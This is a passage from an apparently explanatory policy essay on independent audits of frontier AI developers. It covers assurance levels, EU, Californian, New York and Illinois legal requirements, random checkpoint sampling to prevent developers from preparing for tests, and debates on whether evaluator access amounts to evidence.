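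At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 relies on even fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, verification is continuous, and auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

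The levels help readers judge how much preparation could have distorted a result. A developer that hands over an unrepresentative checkpoint and lies about it may well deceive the auditors at AAL-1, but auditors at AAL-4 would have to detect the deception. METR's study at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because it used internal data and interviews to examine the company's research as a whole. METR's continuing presence is a feature of the higher levels, but is not enough by itself for METR to rule out deception.

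### What the law requires

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider complies with the Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

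The provider will usually know about an Article 92 evaluation in advance. A request for access must give its reasons and a deadline, and the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. Article 92 sets no minimum or maximum notice period and does not specify how long testing lasts or which checkpoint the provider must supply. It leaves detailed arrangements to later rules. The article does not prevent officials from testing a released model through an ordinary account.

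Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or reasonable efforts to find an evaluator fail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of adequate access, including access to the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures.

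For monitoring after release, the code also requires signatories to give enough outside evaluators free access, not to train models on the evaluators' questions without permission, and not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing and publication. But the code does not require unannounced tests, and the developer knows when its pre-release evaluators will start because it appoints them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors, and their reports on new models must state how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use an outside evaluator, and it does not set rules for notice, access or test length. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this prohibition might apply to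 a developer that tested one model and presented the result as evidence about another.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it gives evaluators no right to enter a company or test a model without warning. The reporting deadline can still help because it produces dated records between evaluations.

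Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These developers could then no longer avoid an audit by declining to invite auditors. But an annual requirement does not by itself determine how much notice developers get, whether auditors test models or only read documents, or whether anyone checks between audits. If the audits fall at about the same time each year, developers will be able to prepare shortly beforehand and relax afterwards, as nursing homes can.

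### Whether surprise is possible when the developer supplies the model

A developer has to set up access before anyone can test an unreleased model, so it will always know that some test is coming. This is a good objection to unannounced visits before release, but an evaluator can keep other things unpredictable, such as which checkpoints it tests. For example, the developer might save twenty checkpoints during the last month of training and record a hash of each one as it goes. If the evaluator then picks three at random, preparing one special checkpoint would be nearly useless, because it would have only a 15% chance of being picked, and even then the evaluator could compare it with the other two.

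Even if they announce an audit in advance, evaluators can also choose past dates to examine from protected records, keep their questions private until testing starts, and test the model through ordinary accounts after release.

### Whether surprise harms cooperation

Developers may share less with evaluators who seem to be trying to catch them out. This could make evaluators' work harder, because they rely on developers for explanations, technical help and reports of incidents. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, predictable inspections can also encourage a firm to admit its faults.

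The two sides can reduce the conflict by separating the tasks. They could hold scheduled meetings about incidents and technical problems, and agree in the contract that the evaluator will draw a random sample of monitoring records every few months. If every developer accepts the same rule, a random check doesn't suggest that any one company is under suspicion. The objection is stronger where participation is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the checks can leave. Evaluators then have to settle for terms that developers will accept, or wait for a law that makes the checks compulsory.

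### Access and evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, a Brookings article of September 2026, raises another objection. Six people with access to thousands of documents may read the wrong ones, misunderstand the right ones or lack a test that could settle the question. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

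Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra's reasons are that competing companies could learn which safety methods work, outside scientists could help set standards, and readers could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. Readers' ability to judge the evaluators would make it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a friendly one.

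This does not require publishing everything. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts and code. Where trade secrets prevent publication, a second evaluator or a regulator could read the full evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion. Readers would still depend on someone else's judgement, but not solely on that of an organisation the developer chose.

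Cotra also argues that it is too early to talk mainly about verifying companies' claims, because most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. A developer can truthfully say that it "monitors its internal agents" whether it reviews 5% of their actions or 95%. An embedded evaluator could measure the share, find out what the monitoring misses, and publish both.
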